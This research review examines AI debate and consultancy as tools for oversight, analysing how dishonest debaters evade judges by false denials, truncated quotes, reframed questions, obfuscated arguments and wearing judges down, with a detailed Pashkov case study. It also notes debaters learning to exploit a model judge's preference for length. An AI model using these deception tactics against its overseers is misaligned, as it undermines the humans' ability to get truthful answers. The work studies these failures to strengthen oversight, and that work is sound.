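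If neither debater knows the judge's views, neither can tailor arguments to them. Carro and colleagues (2026) recorded human judges' beliefs without telling the debaters, and the judges' accuracy still rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. The truthful debaters could correct many mistaken judges without knowing which ones were mistaken. It is unknown whether they would have corrected more with that knowledge, or whether the dishonest debaters would have made better use of it.

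## Dodging and reframing the judge's questions

A judge who suspects that a debater is just being agreeable can ask for proof. The critic's third premise is that a dishonest debater can avoid giving proof and lose nothing. Whether that's true depends a good deal on the kind of evasion, because a judge can spot some kinds by rereading the transcript and others only by reading the hidden story.

### Five ways to avoid answering

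In the example of the invented pilot, the judge asks the debater who says the pilot left for money to quote any passage in which she is afraid. That debater has read the passage in which the pilot panics underground.

| Form of evasion | The debater's reply | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False denial | No passage shows her afraid | The story, or an opponent who has read it |
| Partial compliance | Quotes her entering the mine and stops before the panic | The missing lines |
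| Answering a related question | Describes how calmly she flew through a storm | Rereading the judge's question |
| Asking for a rephrasing | Asks whether a moment's worry counts as fear | A second, more precise question |
| Changing the standard of proof | Says no passage states her motive, so the judge should go by her general character | Rereading the judge's question |

A debater can reframe a judge's question by answering an easier related question or by replacing the judge's standard of proof with one that is easier to meet.

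A truthful debater might give almost any of these replies in good faith. The passage may be too long for the quote limit, the question may be unclear, or the evidence may not exist. When a consultant defending the wrong answer about Pashkov asked the judge to rephrase a request, the request really was hard to follow. In another of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge wanted proof that scorpion-like aliens planned to hold the hero for ransom, and the debater replied that the story broke off too early to provide any. A reply is an evasion only if the speaker could have given what the judge asked for, and the judge usually can't tell whether the speaker could have.

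*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a scheme researchers use to classify politicians' answers, with nine labels in three groups. A clear reply is explicit. An ambivalent reply is implicit, general, partial, a dodge or a deflection. In a clear non-reply, the speaker declines to answer, claims ignorance or asks for clarification. The scheme usefully separates "I don't know" from a change of subject, but it classifies what the speaker said, not what the speaker knew, so feigned and real ignorance get the same label. A false denial would presumably be labelled explicit and so count as a clear reply.

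### What judges fail to get out of consultants

Most of the evidence that evasion works comes from consultancy, which has no opponent. Dishonest human consultants deceived Michael and colleagues' judges 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of all the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict (about 13 cases), the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports the same error at 74 per cent (roughly 75 cases).

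Khan and colleagues report that consultants usually misled the judge by quoting passages that made the wrong answer look plausible and avoiding those that would have disproved it. The judge asked for contrary evidence but often did not get any. Only 14 per cent of the judges' errors involved believing a consultant who had no plausible evidence.

The difference between 52 and 74 per cent isn't evidence of a trend, because the experiments had different setups. The first figure comes from human consultants and human judges who could ask questions for as long as they liked, and the second from GPT-4-Turbo consultants and a fixed three rounds. Khan and colleagues also combined two kinds of consultancy. In the interactive kind, the human judge asked the questions, but in the static kind GPT-4-Turbo asked them and the human only read the result. Some of the 74 per cent therefore reflects a model's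 failure to extract evidence from another model. In both experiments, the category doesn't distinguish questions the consultant dodged from questions nobody thought to ask.

Deceiving a judge also takes skill. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were more accurate when it was dishonest (87 per cent) than when it was honest (74 per cent). The researchers suggest that a badly executed lie is a strong signal of dishonesty, whereas judges always have some doubt about an honest consultant. Participants found that GPT-4 often revealed its dishonesty when they asked about the other answer or requested a summary of the whole story. GPT-4 was a 2023 model with little skill at deception, so its failures are weak evidence about what later models could hide.

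### Why a flat denial is hard to punish

In the feedback sessions that Michael and colleagues held, one piece of advice for dishonest consultants was to say that the text contains no evidence for the other answer if the judge asks for it.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why this is so effective. Suppose an honest consultant always says that no contrary evidence exists, and a dishonest one says so 90 per cent of the time. The judge starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the consultant is honest. After a denial, that chance becomes

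$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.53$$

The judge has used one question and moved three percentage points in the consultant's favour. The question exposes the one liar in ten who admits to the evidence, but it makes the other nine look slightly more honest than before.

Now add an opponent who has read the story and exposes 80 per cent of false denials. Only 18 per cent of dishonest debaters (0.9 × 0.2) will both deny the evidence and get away with it, so a denial that goes unchallenged means much more:

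$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.18} \approx 0.85$$

The judge's question is the same in both cases. What has changed is that somebody present can contradict the answer.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If the opponent exposes only half of false denials, the 85 per cent falls to 69. The calculation also assumes that nobody manages to make a true denial look false. Verified quotes make that difficult, though a line quoted out of context might do it. And honest consultants probably wouldn't always deny that contrary evidence exists, because the experimenters chose the most tempting wrong answer for each question and the story will often contain something in its favour. If honest consultants denied it only 80 per cent of the time, a denial in a consultancy would slightly lower the judge's confidence in the speaker, from 50 per cent to 47.

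The participants had noticed that a flat denial may make a judge wonder why anyone would offer an answer that has no support in the text. They therefore advised dishonest consultants that acting compliant can also be useful, especially once the judge grows suspicious. A consultant can look candid by giving the judge a weak piece of evidence for the other side and then explaining it away.

### Questions that are harder to dodge

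The matching advice for judges was not to believe a speaker merely for engaging with them. Judges and debaters were also advised to be as cooperative as possible and to address even unimportant questions. If everyone follows this advice, the judge can't use cooperation to decide whom to believe.

The more useful tips were about how to word questions. A judge can ask for evidence that disproves the other answer instead of evidence that supports it, which makes "it's not in the story" a less comfortable reply. A judge can also suggest their own account of how the other answer might be true. Any consultant, honest or not, will then work harder to find evidence against that account, and this gives a dishonest one more chances to slip up. The judge can also name the exact lines they want to see.

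That last method worked in a consultancy about a story called "Muck Man", in which people become "changelings", with bodies altered to suit other planets. The question was what the main benefit of becoming a changeling seemed to be. The consultant argued for superhuman powers, but the correct answer was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences.

Early on, the consultant quoted the fragment "advantages of changeling bodies were greater", and the judge asked what came before and after it. The consultant supplied a few more words and a favourable summary of the paragraph. Later the judge asked whether people who become changelings usually want to. The consultant replied that it was always voluntary and quoted a law about informed consent. This answers a related but different question, since people can volunteer for something they don't want, particularly if the alternative is prison. The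 judge's credence in the wrong answer rose from 55 to 75 per cent in that round, although other answers in the same speech may have contributed.

A gap in the quoted text changed the judge's mind. Each verified quote came with numbers marking its position in the story, so the judge could see that the consultant had left out a stretch immediately after the "advantages" fragment, and asked for it by number. The consultant quoted the words on either side of one remaining gap. The judge demanded the rest, "COMPLETELY", and the consultant then quoted the missing words, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge's credence in the wrong answer dropped from 40 per cent to 10. In a last speech, the consultant tried to reframe the question, arguing that the main character, at least, had wanted powers. The judge replied that the question was about changelings in general, and stopped there,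 noting that the "dodginess around the quotes" had not helped.

The judge had held out for nine speeches. Stopping when 75 per cent confident in the wrong answer would have scored −2 before penalties, while the final verdict scored −0.15, and the four extra rounds added only 0.20 in penalties. Persisting was well worth it, but Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical for consultancies. It also depended on the story being short and its words being numbered. In a case with thousands of documents, the judge would have no visible gap to ask about.

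### Do listeners notice a dodge?

The "Muck Man" judge seems to have let "always voluntary" pass at first. Psychologists have found that listeners often do this. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed people a four-minute mock political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care. The moderator's question was about health care for some viewers and illegal drugs for others. Afterwards, the viewers picked which of four questions they thought the speaker had been asked.

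Among viewers given no special instructions, 88 per cent chose correctly when the answer fitted the question, and 39 per cent did when the speaker dodged the drugs question. After the dodge, 25 per cent of viewers told to think about whether they liked the speakers chose correctly, which is what guessing would produce. Among viewers told beforehand to watch for dodges, 69 per cent did. In a later experiment, keeping the question on screen during the answer raised the share who chose correctly from 39 to 88 per cent.

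A dodge can also go unpunished when listeners remember the question. Rogers and Norton had another group rate the speaker for trust, likeability, honesty and ability on a six-point scale. He averaged 3.46 for answering the right question and 3.28 for dodging the drugs question, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who recalled the drugs question rated him about the same as those who didn't. But his rating fell to 2.75 when he gave the health-care answer to a question about the War on Terror. In a further experiment, he was rated lower for answering the right question with "um"s and pauses (2.78) than for fluently answering the wrong one (3.24).

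A judge in an AI debate is in a better position than these viewers because the judge wrote the question, wants the answer and can scroll back to check. The closest match is therefore the condition with the question on screen. But the 88 per cent in that condition is the share who could name the question afterwards, which a caption makes easy, rather than the share who noticed that the answer was about something else. The mismatch was also crude, since drugs and health care are different topics. A capable debater can stay on the judge's topic and change one word, as the consultant did by turning "want to" into "voluntary".

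### Can a language model notice for the judge?

A model can compare each reply with the question without getting bored or charmed as a television viewer does, and several groups have recently tested how well models make this comparison. One task at SemEval-2026, a competition for language-processing systems, was to classify answers given by US presidents. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes the dataset as 3,756 question-and-answer pairs from 287 White House interview transcripts. It probably contains many evasive answers, since *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) cites research in which politicians gave clear replies to only 39 to 46 per cent of questions in television interviews.

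The organisers scored systems by macro-F1, which combines how often a system's labels are right with how many true cases it finds, averaged over the categories. A perfect score is 1. When sorting replies into clear, ambivalent and non-reply, the best system scored 0.89 and the median was 0.72, according to the leaderboard in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). Naming the type of evasion was harder, and the combination of language models in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) scored 0.80 on the three groups but 0.59 on the nine types of evasion. The scoring was also generous, because a system got credit for matching any one of several human annotators.

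For a judge, the worst error is mistaking an unclear reply for a clear one. The CSE-UOI system, which came third, caught 87 per cent of the ambivalent replies in a development set of 308, but 28 per cent of the replies it labelled clear were not.

Replies full of detail seem to be especially good at fooling models. *EvasionBench* (2026) covers earnings calls, where company executives answer questions about their results. When an analyst asked "how much" and the executive listed specific actions without giving a number, the benchmark's own model, Eva-4B, tended to call the answer direct, while human annotators marked it down for missing the point of the question. About a third of the errors were shared by five or six of the top models, so a vote among several models wouldn't fix them. However, *EvasionBench* suggests that people might disagree on these cases too.

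A judge can recognise evasion and still reward it, as one example from *RankJudge* (2026) shows. In the paper, model judges compare two conversations, one of which has a planted flaw. The flaw in this example was a reply about a seed company that sounded substantive, with percentages and product names, but never explained the mechanisms the user had asked about. Every judge identified the flaw as evasion, but six placed it in the wrong turn and four preferred the conversation that contained it.

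Better models may well close some of these gaps, but they can't close all of them from the transcript, because a checker of this kind assesses only whether a reply fits the question. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) instructs the model to use only the question and the answer. From those, no model could tell that "no passage shows her afraid" is false, or that a quote stops one sentence too soon. Catching either requires access to the story, or an opponent who has it.

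### Evasion in front of an opponent

Michael and colleagues published a few human debates chosen at random, and evasion failed in two of them. In one, about who owned an asteroid, the truthful debater quoted a line stating that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater said that the character speaking was lying and that her grandfather had bought the asteroid. The judge, by then 91 per cent sure of the truthful side, asked for evidence of both claims. The dishonest debater's quotes established neither. The judge noted that they didn't even show the grandfather had bought the asteroid, and ended the debate 99 per cent sure of the truthful side. In the other debate, the judge asked for evidence about a royal family, and the debater eventually replied, "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy". The judge voted for the opponent.

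Neither case was much of a test. In the first, the truthful debater had a quote that gave the answer almost word for word, and in the second, the dodge was a joke. The judge could also spot both dodges from the transcript without needing an opponent to point them out.

A judge needs an opponent to expose a false denial, because an unanswered one looks exactly like a true one, but opponents don't always respond. Michael and colleagues found a "lack of clash", where the truthful debater failed to respond to the other side, in 21 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong (about five debates). Khan and colleagues found it in 26 per cent of the debates that their judges got wrong (about 15).

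Truthful debaters also sometimes leave the judge's questions unanswered. Khan and colleagues noted this in about three of the debates with wrong verdicts, or 5 per cent. That percentage includes static debates, in which the judge asks nothing, so the rate among interactive debates was probably closer to 10 per cent. Debaters have only 150 words to answer the judge, rebut their opponent and quote the story, so they may run out of room.

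This makes it risky for a judge to treat every missing answer as a sign of lying. If, hypothetically, dishonest debaters failed to answer 30 per cent of a judge's questions and truthful ones 20 per cent, an unanswered question should raise the judge's confidence that the debater is dishonest from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. If the two rates were equal, it should not change the judge's confidence at all. The real rates can't be calculated from the error counts, which cover only wrong verdicts. But Michael and colleagues asked judges after every session to rate from 1 to 5 how well each debater had addressed their concerns. Comparing those ratings for truthful and dishonest debaters across all the debates would give a first estimate.

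## Long exchanges and tired judges

Getting a straight answer from an evasive debater can take a long time. In the "Muck Man" consultancy, the judge needed nine speeches to uncover one sentence. The critic's fourth premise is that long exchanges make judges worse, so even a question that exposes a lie may do more harm than good.

Three different effects could lie behind this, and they would show up differently in an experiment.

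| Effect | What happens | Can it affect an AI judge? | Likely sign in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | A person loses concentration and reads less carefully | No | More mistakes late in a sitting |
| Overload | The transcript is too long or repetitive to weigh properly | Yes | More mistakes on longer transcripts, even for a fresh reader |
| Stopping too soon | Another round feels like too much trouble | Only if the model decides when to stop | More mistakes in the shortest debates |

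Fatigue and overload would support the premise directly, while stopping too soon supports it only indirectly, because the mistakes occur in exchanges that should have been longer.

### Debates that ended too soon

Human debates in the experiment by Michael and colleagues averaged 2.7 rounds, and human consultancies averaged 4.0. The average session was about 1,000 words, so even the consultancies were fairly short. Judges also didn't have to read everything in one sitting, because participants could log in and take their turns at any time. The Pashkov judge who overlooked the small arms blamed "where I was mentally last week". The judge made that mistake after a single pair of speeches, so a long transcript can't have caused it.

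Judges scored −0.89 on average in the debates and −1.24 in the consultancies, compared with −1 for stopping at 50 per cent before anyone has argued. Michael and colleagues conclude that, because of the penalty for each round, the average judge of a human consultancy would have done better to flip a coin. But the penalty is too small to explain that result, since four rounds subtract 0.20 points and the consultancy average would have been about −1.04 without them. The difference in length accounts for only about 0.07 of the 0.35 points between debate and consultancy. Most of the gap comes from the judges' final credences. A judge who is 95 per cent sure of the wrong answer loses 4.3 points, which equals the penalty for 86 extra rounds.

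Six of the debates with wrong verdicts ended after one round, and two ended as soon as the judge changed sides. These eight debates, a third of those with wrong verdicts, may have been too short. Both kinds of early ending were rarer among the wrong verdicts in consultancies, at 8 and 4 per cent respectively.

These figures don't prove that stopping early caused the mistakes, because Michael and colleagues don't say how many correct verdicts also came after one round. If a quarter of all debates ended that quickly, the one-round debates were no more prone to error than the rest. Still, a judge could plausibly go wrong by stopping before either debater has answered the other's opening statement.

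Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped, despite the small score penalty for another round, because judging took time and effort that the scoring did not account for. By a rough calculation, a calibrated judge who is 90 per cent confident should continue if another round is likely to bring them to about 91.5 per cent. If the effort feels like losing a further 0.1 points, they will continue only if they expect to reach about 94 per cent, and so will turn down some rounds that would have improved the score.

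The critic can fairly say that laborious questioning might make judges quit early. A minimum debate length would address that more directly than asking fewer questions, which would be an odd remedy for debates that ended before the judge had heard enough.

### Setting the number of rounds in advance

Comparing long debates with short ones is misleading when the participants decide when to stop, because hard questions tend to take longer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines language models that debate one another to reach an answer, with no human judge. About 24 per cent of the debates ended after one round, and 37 per cent lasted five or more. The published shares imply that one-round debates reached the right answer about 90 per cent of the time and longer ones about 45 per cent.

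The extra rounds may not have caused the errors, since models probably settle easy questions quickly and keep arguing over hard ones. Debates of more than one round also produced 61 per cent of the correct answers. The paper treats length as a warning sign but doesn't claim that additional rounds are useless.

A fairer test gives every question the same number of rounds. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports one in which model judges decided 400 QuALITY questions after up to six rounds. Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate at judging debates after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, stayed about as accurate. In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds.

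Since a language model doesn't get tired, the weaker judges' decline looks like overload. The amount of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because with the usual limit of 150 words per speech, a six-round debate has at most 1,800 words, which GPT-3.5-Turbo could easily take in. The model may have struggled to weigh the arguments against each other, and repetition could have made this harder. When GPT-4 debated in Michael and colleagues' experiment, 35 per cent of the quoted material had appeared earlier in the debate, compared with 3 per cent when people debated. Another round between AI debaters may therefore add little new evidence.

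Khan and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the rounds continue. Another of their results seems to contradict this. GPT-4-Turbo, which rated the debaters' candidate arguments, gave the dishonest debater lower ratings in later rounds and the truthful debater higher ones.

Both could be true if different judges respond differently. The ratings came from GPT-4-Turbo, whose verdicts held steady, while accuracy fell most clearly with weaker judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo might be fooled by late arguments that don't fool GPT-4-Turbo, or it might lose track of good evidence from earlier rounds. Asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate the arguments round by round would help show which. For now, the ratings give no reason to think that a dishonest debater can wear down a strong judge just by continuing to argue.

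The consultancy result is more awkward for the critic, because the judge asked questions in every round of consultancy, while the debates in this test had no questions. As the consultancies went on, both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive, and judges became more accurate overall. Accuracy did have more room to improve in consultancy than in debate, since model judges were right only 54 per cent of the time in the main three-round consultancy trials. Khan and colleagues think the questioning made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant.

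In later experiments with language models, most of the benefit also came early. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses debating models to rate the safety of AI outputs. It measures accuracy by κ, where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference answers and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score rose from 0.57 without debate to 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three, then fell slightly to 0.72 after five.

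In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback for one to five rounds. Their joint answers were most accurate after one round, at 79.7 per cent. One of the models, Llama-3, did worse in longer debates mainly because it got stuck in loops. No separate judge questioned the models, and neither was assigned to defend a false answer, so the result is better evidence about repetitive conversations than about judges under pressure.

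An extra round can also help a weak judge. In the training runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the problem-solving model learned to exploit a weaker judge's mistakes more easily, but adding a round in which the model replied to its critic compensated for this. The result is compatible with GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline in much longer debates, since the extra round only took the exchange from two speeches to three, and a judge may benefit from one reply without benefiting from five.

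### Do human judges get tired?

Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges during the practice phase, and 16 of the 21 responded. Seven (44 per cent) said more than three rounds would be useful. None said they usually decided after the first round. Nine found longer arguments easier to judge, and six said length made no difference.

These judges don't seem exhausted, though just over half of them did not ask for more rounds. Judges who want more rounds may not become more accurate with them. The survey also doesn't cover how judges would feel after ten or twenty rounds.

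The researchers then tested speech length by giving some human judges speeches of 80 to 110 words and others speeches of 300 to 350. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86 and 92 per cent across all the team's experiments with GPT-4 debaters, so tripling speech length doesn't seem to have made a large difference. The test didn't add any questions or rounds.

Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues include a category for tiredness in their error analyses. The closest is inattention, such as missing an argument. In Michael and colleagues' study, missed arguments accounted for 38 per cent of wrong verdicts in debates but only 20 per cent in consultancies, although consultancies lasted longer. This comparison can't rule out fatigue, because the category covers only arguments from someone defending the correct answer, and nobody defends it when the consultant is dishonest.

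Participants in Michael and colleagues' study advised one another to hide their frustration, which is some evidence of strain. When they gave this advice, however, the feedback sessions dealt mostly with consultancies and AI debaters. Judges agreed that human consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than human debates, because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. Twelve of the 16 judges in Khan and colleagues' survey also found debates easier. An opposing debater gives the judge more to read but may do much of the cross-examination for them.

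Other experimenters have tried to keep judges from tiring, which makes tiredness harder to study. Carro and colleagues limited each speech to 100 words to hold their judges' attention. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 participants for reading faster than 400 words per minute or failing a comprehension check. Such exclusions are a sensible way to keep careless answers out of the data, but they may also remove the judges a long debate would affect most.

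Liu and colleagues found signs that length can influence a verdict. Making one side's speeches longer moved judges an estimated 11.1 percentage points towards that side, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3, so there may be no effect. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so judges may not have been responding to length alone. Since only one side's speeches grew, the experiment tests whether length favours the wordier debater rather than whether a long exchange tires the judge.

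### Prolonging a debate on purpose

A dishonest debater who is losing has good reason to keep the judge uncertain. Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, a debater scores −3.32 if the judge ends up giving their answer a 10 per cent probability. If the debater confuses the judge enough to bring it back to 50 per cent, the score rises to −1. Additional rounds don't lower the debater's score, because the designers didn't want to encourage a losing debater to give up by making weak arguments.

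Only the judge can extend the debate in that design, but a debater can encourage the judge to do so by only partly answering each question. An AI debater can produce another speech with little effort, but a human judge still has to read it. Michael and colleagues note a similar complaint about adversarial courts, where trials can become so slow and costly that lawyers accept plea bargains against their clients' interests.

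A dishonest debater can produce this confusion with an obfuscated argument, which Michael and colleagues describe as a long argument with many separate parts. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can confidently say which part contains the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered the tactic in 2020, when they had people debate counterintuitive physics questions.

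A mathematical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a quick test proves that an enormous number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody has found them. At least one of those factors must be no larger than the number's square root. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no such factor up to some point X and none between X and the square root. The truthful debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without learning where a factor lies, which may take more computing power than anyone has.

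In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting game, Bob could always point to the half of the range that Alice had miscounted, because the theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters can lack the power to find a mistake even when they can prove that one exists.

A judge's questions may not help much either. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the judge thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that all of them are sound and a 50 per cent chance that exactly one is false. The judge asks about ten different steps chosen at random, and can recognise the false one if it comes up. Even if the argument contains a false step, there is a 90 per cent chance that all ten will pass. If they do, the judge's confidence in the argument rises from 50 per cent to about 53, the same small gain that a consultant could get from a flat denial. If each question took a round, the ten would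 also have incurred a half-point penalty under Michael and colleagues' rule. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because a sound argument may need just as many steps.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their debaters could look up disputed claims in a short story and quote the relevant lines, whereas those in the physics debates had no source text. Only one of the 24 debates with wrong verdicts was hard for even an attentive judge to follow. Khan and colleagues attributed about five of their judges' errors in debates to this kind of confusion. Michael and colleagues accept that harder questions might make the problem worse. They suggest that a judge who can't follow the argument should report low confidence. That would avoid a confident mistake, but a debater stalling for a near-tie would get one.

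The judge also asked no questions in the physics debates, so a debater can construct an obfuscated argument without them. Questions could still give the debater more opportunities to extend the argument, by answering each doubt with another set of claims.

Changing the rules of debate may stop obfuscation from helping a debater win. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have one debater break an argument into smaller claims while the other estimates the probability that each is true. The first debater must then choose an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw, the second debater can assign low probabilities to the claims and win, because the first can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

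Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works on average without requiring the honest doubter to do much more computation than a dishonest opponent. But it also makes some correct arguments lose. To be sure of winning, an honest debater needs an argument whose conclusion holds even if the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An earlier version of the main theorem defined this condition incorrectly, and the researchers have since corrected it.

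*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closer to showing a debater learning to use length against a judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the model judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also left the critic less room to explain legitimate objections. Training can therefore teach a debater to exploit a model judge's preference for length, but these runs did not test whether long replies tire human judges.

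No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of deliberately exhausting the judge. An experiment with human judges could tell some dishonest debaters to prolong the exchange and others to argue normally, with the same quotes available to both groups. Rested judges who had not taken part could then read the transcripts. The original judges' errors would more likely be due to fatigue if the rested judges did much better, and probably due to the transcripts themselves if they did no better.

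## One question judged twice

Michael and colleagues print complete transcripts of a debate and a consultancy on why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. The debate judge finished 99 per cent sure of the correct answer, that Pashkov wanted scapegoats. The consultancy judge voted for the wrong answer, that he wanted to cause trouble for the Americans.

The researchers chose these transcripts by hand because debate had worked on this question and consultancy had not, and they presented them under the heading "Cherry-Picked Transcripts". The pair can therefore show how a judge's questions help or fail, but not how often they do. Larger samples are better for measuring frequency. For example, when Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the consultant, human judges' accuracy was 51.3 per cent before the consultancy and 48.8 per cent after it.

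Besides the presence of an opponent, the two sessions differed in their judges, since nobody could judge the same story twice. The dishonest speaker was probably the same person in both, because parts of the two opening speeches match almost word for word.

### The frame-up in the story

In Fetler's *The Cool War* (1963), Pashkov goes to Stockholm to kidnap an American colonel from a hospital and take his place. On the way, he visits two Cuban agents who are buying weapons. He pockets an invoice from their table, offers them ammunition and phones the Soviet embassy to order it. When the official there says one item is too risky, Pashkov replies that it "will fall to local authorities by tomorrow". After he hangs up, the next line reads like his own thought: "Give the Cubans enough to expect more—make sure they stay in town."

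Before dawn he steals a flying ambulance from the hospital and leaves the invoice in a stolen car nearby. The police trace the invoice to the Cubans, arrest them and find the arms. The Cubans protest that "a fat little Russian" has framed them.

The case for the wrong answer rests mainly on one remark. When the Cubans ask what Pashkov has come to deliver, he says, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quote is genuine, but he is talking to customers he is about to betray. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes the general problem that even truthful evidence can mislead, because its framing affects how people interpret it.

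### Eleven speeches from a dishonest consultant

The consultancy judge began at 50 per cent and heard eleven speeches. In the table, "attrition" means wearing the judge down, whether or not the consultant intended to.

| Speech | The judge's request | The consultant's reply | Credence in the correct answer afterwards | Possible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Outlines the plot and pastes in the "disturbance" remark | 50% | None |
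| 2 | "go for it" | Quotes the remark and the lines before it | 50% | None |
| 3 | Verified quotes for the pasted lines | Verifies some of the arms deal and pastes the rest | 50% | None |
| 4 | Evidence that Pashkov wants trouble for the Americans | Repeats the remark | 50% | Tailoring |
| 5 | Evidence for the other answer | Quotes the Cubans' arrest but stops early | 30% | Evasion |
| 6 | A fuller summary | Leaves out the planted invoice and the arrest | 50% | Evasion |
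| 7 | The first 500 characters of the story | Supplies them | 50% | Attrition |
| 8 | The last 500 characters | Supplies them | 54% | Attrition |
| 9 | Evidence of Pashkov's intentions | Asks for a rephrasing and repeats the remark | 50% | Evasion |
| 10 | A first-person perspective or Pashkov's thoughts | Repeats the remark | 50% | Evasion by reframing |
| 11 | Confirmation that this is the real Pashkov | Argues that it is | 40% | Attrition |

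The consultant sounded helpful throughout, with replies such as "Sure!", "Totally" and "happy to provide quotes!" Early on, after the second speech, the judge warned that they were watching for any line the consultant avoided quoting.

The third speech included the moment when Pashkov pockets the invoice. The consultant pasted the passage as ordinary text, which the system doesn't check. The judge didn't comment on it and had little reason to, because the theft means nothing until the reader knows where the invoice turns up.

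The judge then said there was a lack of evidence that Pashkov wanted trouble for the Americans. The consultant answered in the judge's own terms, claiming that Pashkov "legit says" he is selling weapons to trouble them. The consultant had only one strong quote and would probably have repeated it anyway, though the answer looks tailored to the judge's doubt. The same speech included Pashkov's thought about keeping the Cubans in town, again as unverified text and without the words "to expect more", which explain why he is supplying them at all.

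The judge then asked their best question: what evidence would a dishonest debater use to argue for the other answer? The judge wanted it in yellow, the colour of verified quotes, and banned unverified quotes from then on. The consultant quoted the news of the Cubans' arrest as far as the word "cache", pasted the last few words of the sentence, said they had run out of quote space and offered to "do yellow next turn". In the story, the word "framed" comes 21 words after the point where the consultant stopped.

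The consultant really was short of space, but only because about 320 of the 500 characters allowed for quotes had gone on a conversation about whether Pashkov's face looks brutal enough. That makes evasion likely. It could also have been muddle, since the consultant thought Pashkov had undergone surgery to look like the colonel. (He hadn't, though the truthful debater in the other session made the same mistake.)

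Cutting a quote short is weak evidence of dishonesty by itself. Michael and colleagues also print five randomly chosen human consultancies. All five consultants were defending the correct answer, yet four of them shortened their evidence for lack of room or promised more later. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the experiment's data in *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, so someone could count how often honest and dishonest consultants break off a quote and never finish it.

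Seeing part of the evidence for the correct answer made the judge less confident in it. The consultant had called it a "tough sell", and if this was the other side's best evidence, its case looked weak. A judge who asks for the strongest opposing evidence relies on the speaker to choose it.

The judge now said they were "inching B", towards the wrong answer, and asked for a fuller summary. This revealed the judge's leaning, although the displayed credence of 70 per cent had already done so. The consultant could see that the partial quote had worked and had no reason to complete it. Their summary went straight from the hotel to the colonel's hospital room, omitting both Pashkov's planting of the invoice and the arrest. In the numbering visible to the judge, the planting is at positions 3,711 to 3,732, and the summary's quote from the hospital scene began at 3,760. Omitting the same plot in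 two consecutive speeches is harder to attribute to confusion than omitting it once.

The judge seems to have sensed that something was missing, because their credence went back to 50 per cent. But they never asked for the rest of the arrest passage. They may have forgotten it if days passed between turns, which the protocol allowed. They asked instead for the first and last 500 characters of the story, a tactic participants recommended in feedback sessions. Neither passage mentions the Cubans. These two rounds may have tired the judge, but the consultant was doing what the judge asked.

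The ninth speech is the hardest to label. The judge had complained of an "expressive lack" in the evidence about Pashkov's intentions, and the consultant asked them to rephrase. The request was fair and led to a better question, in which the judge asked for "first person perspective or thoughts". Pashkov's thought about the Cubans fits that description, and the consultant had already pasted a version of it. The consultant instead repeated the "disturbance" remark, calling it evidence "from the real pashkov explaining his intentions".

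That reply replaced a private thought with a sales pitch, so reframing seems the right label. But Pashkov says "we", and a consultant could honestly have read "first person perspective" as including dialogue. The judge accepted the reply and apologised: "aight you right my fault."

The judge had one question left, whether this was the real Pashkov or the colonel disguised as him. After the answer, they gave the wrong side a 60 per cent chance of being right, writing that evidence "could be being hidden here" but that the case was "pretty close to being explicit". No new evidence about Pashkov's motive had appeared for several rounds, so attrition is a plausible explanation for the vote. But the judge never mentioned being tired, and may have thought another round would add nothing.

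Before length penalties, the verdict scored −1.32, compared with −1 for staying at 50 per cent. The judge's suspicion kept their confidence low, which limited the loss but didn't prevent the error. Judges are also often suspicious of honest consultants. In one of the randomly chosen consultancies, the judge wrote that "for all i know key ev could have been left out" and then put 98 per cent on the correct answer.

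### The same question with an opponent

In the debate, the truthful debater quoted both the arrest and the Cubans' complaint of being framed in the opening statement, before the judge had asked anything. The judge overlooked the reference to arms, so their credence in the correct answer still fell from 50 to 30 per cent.

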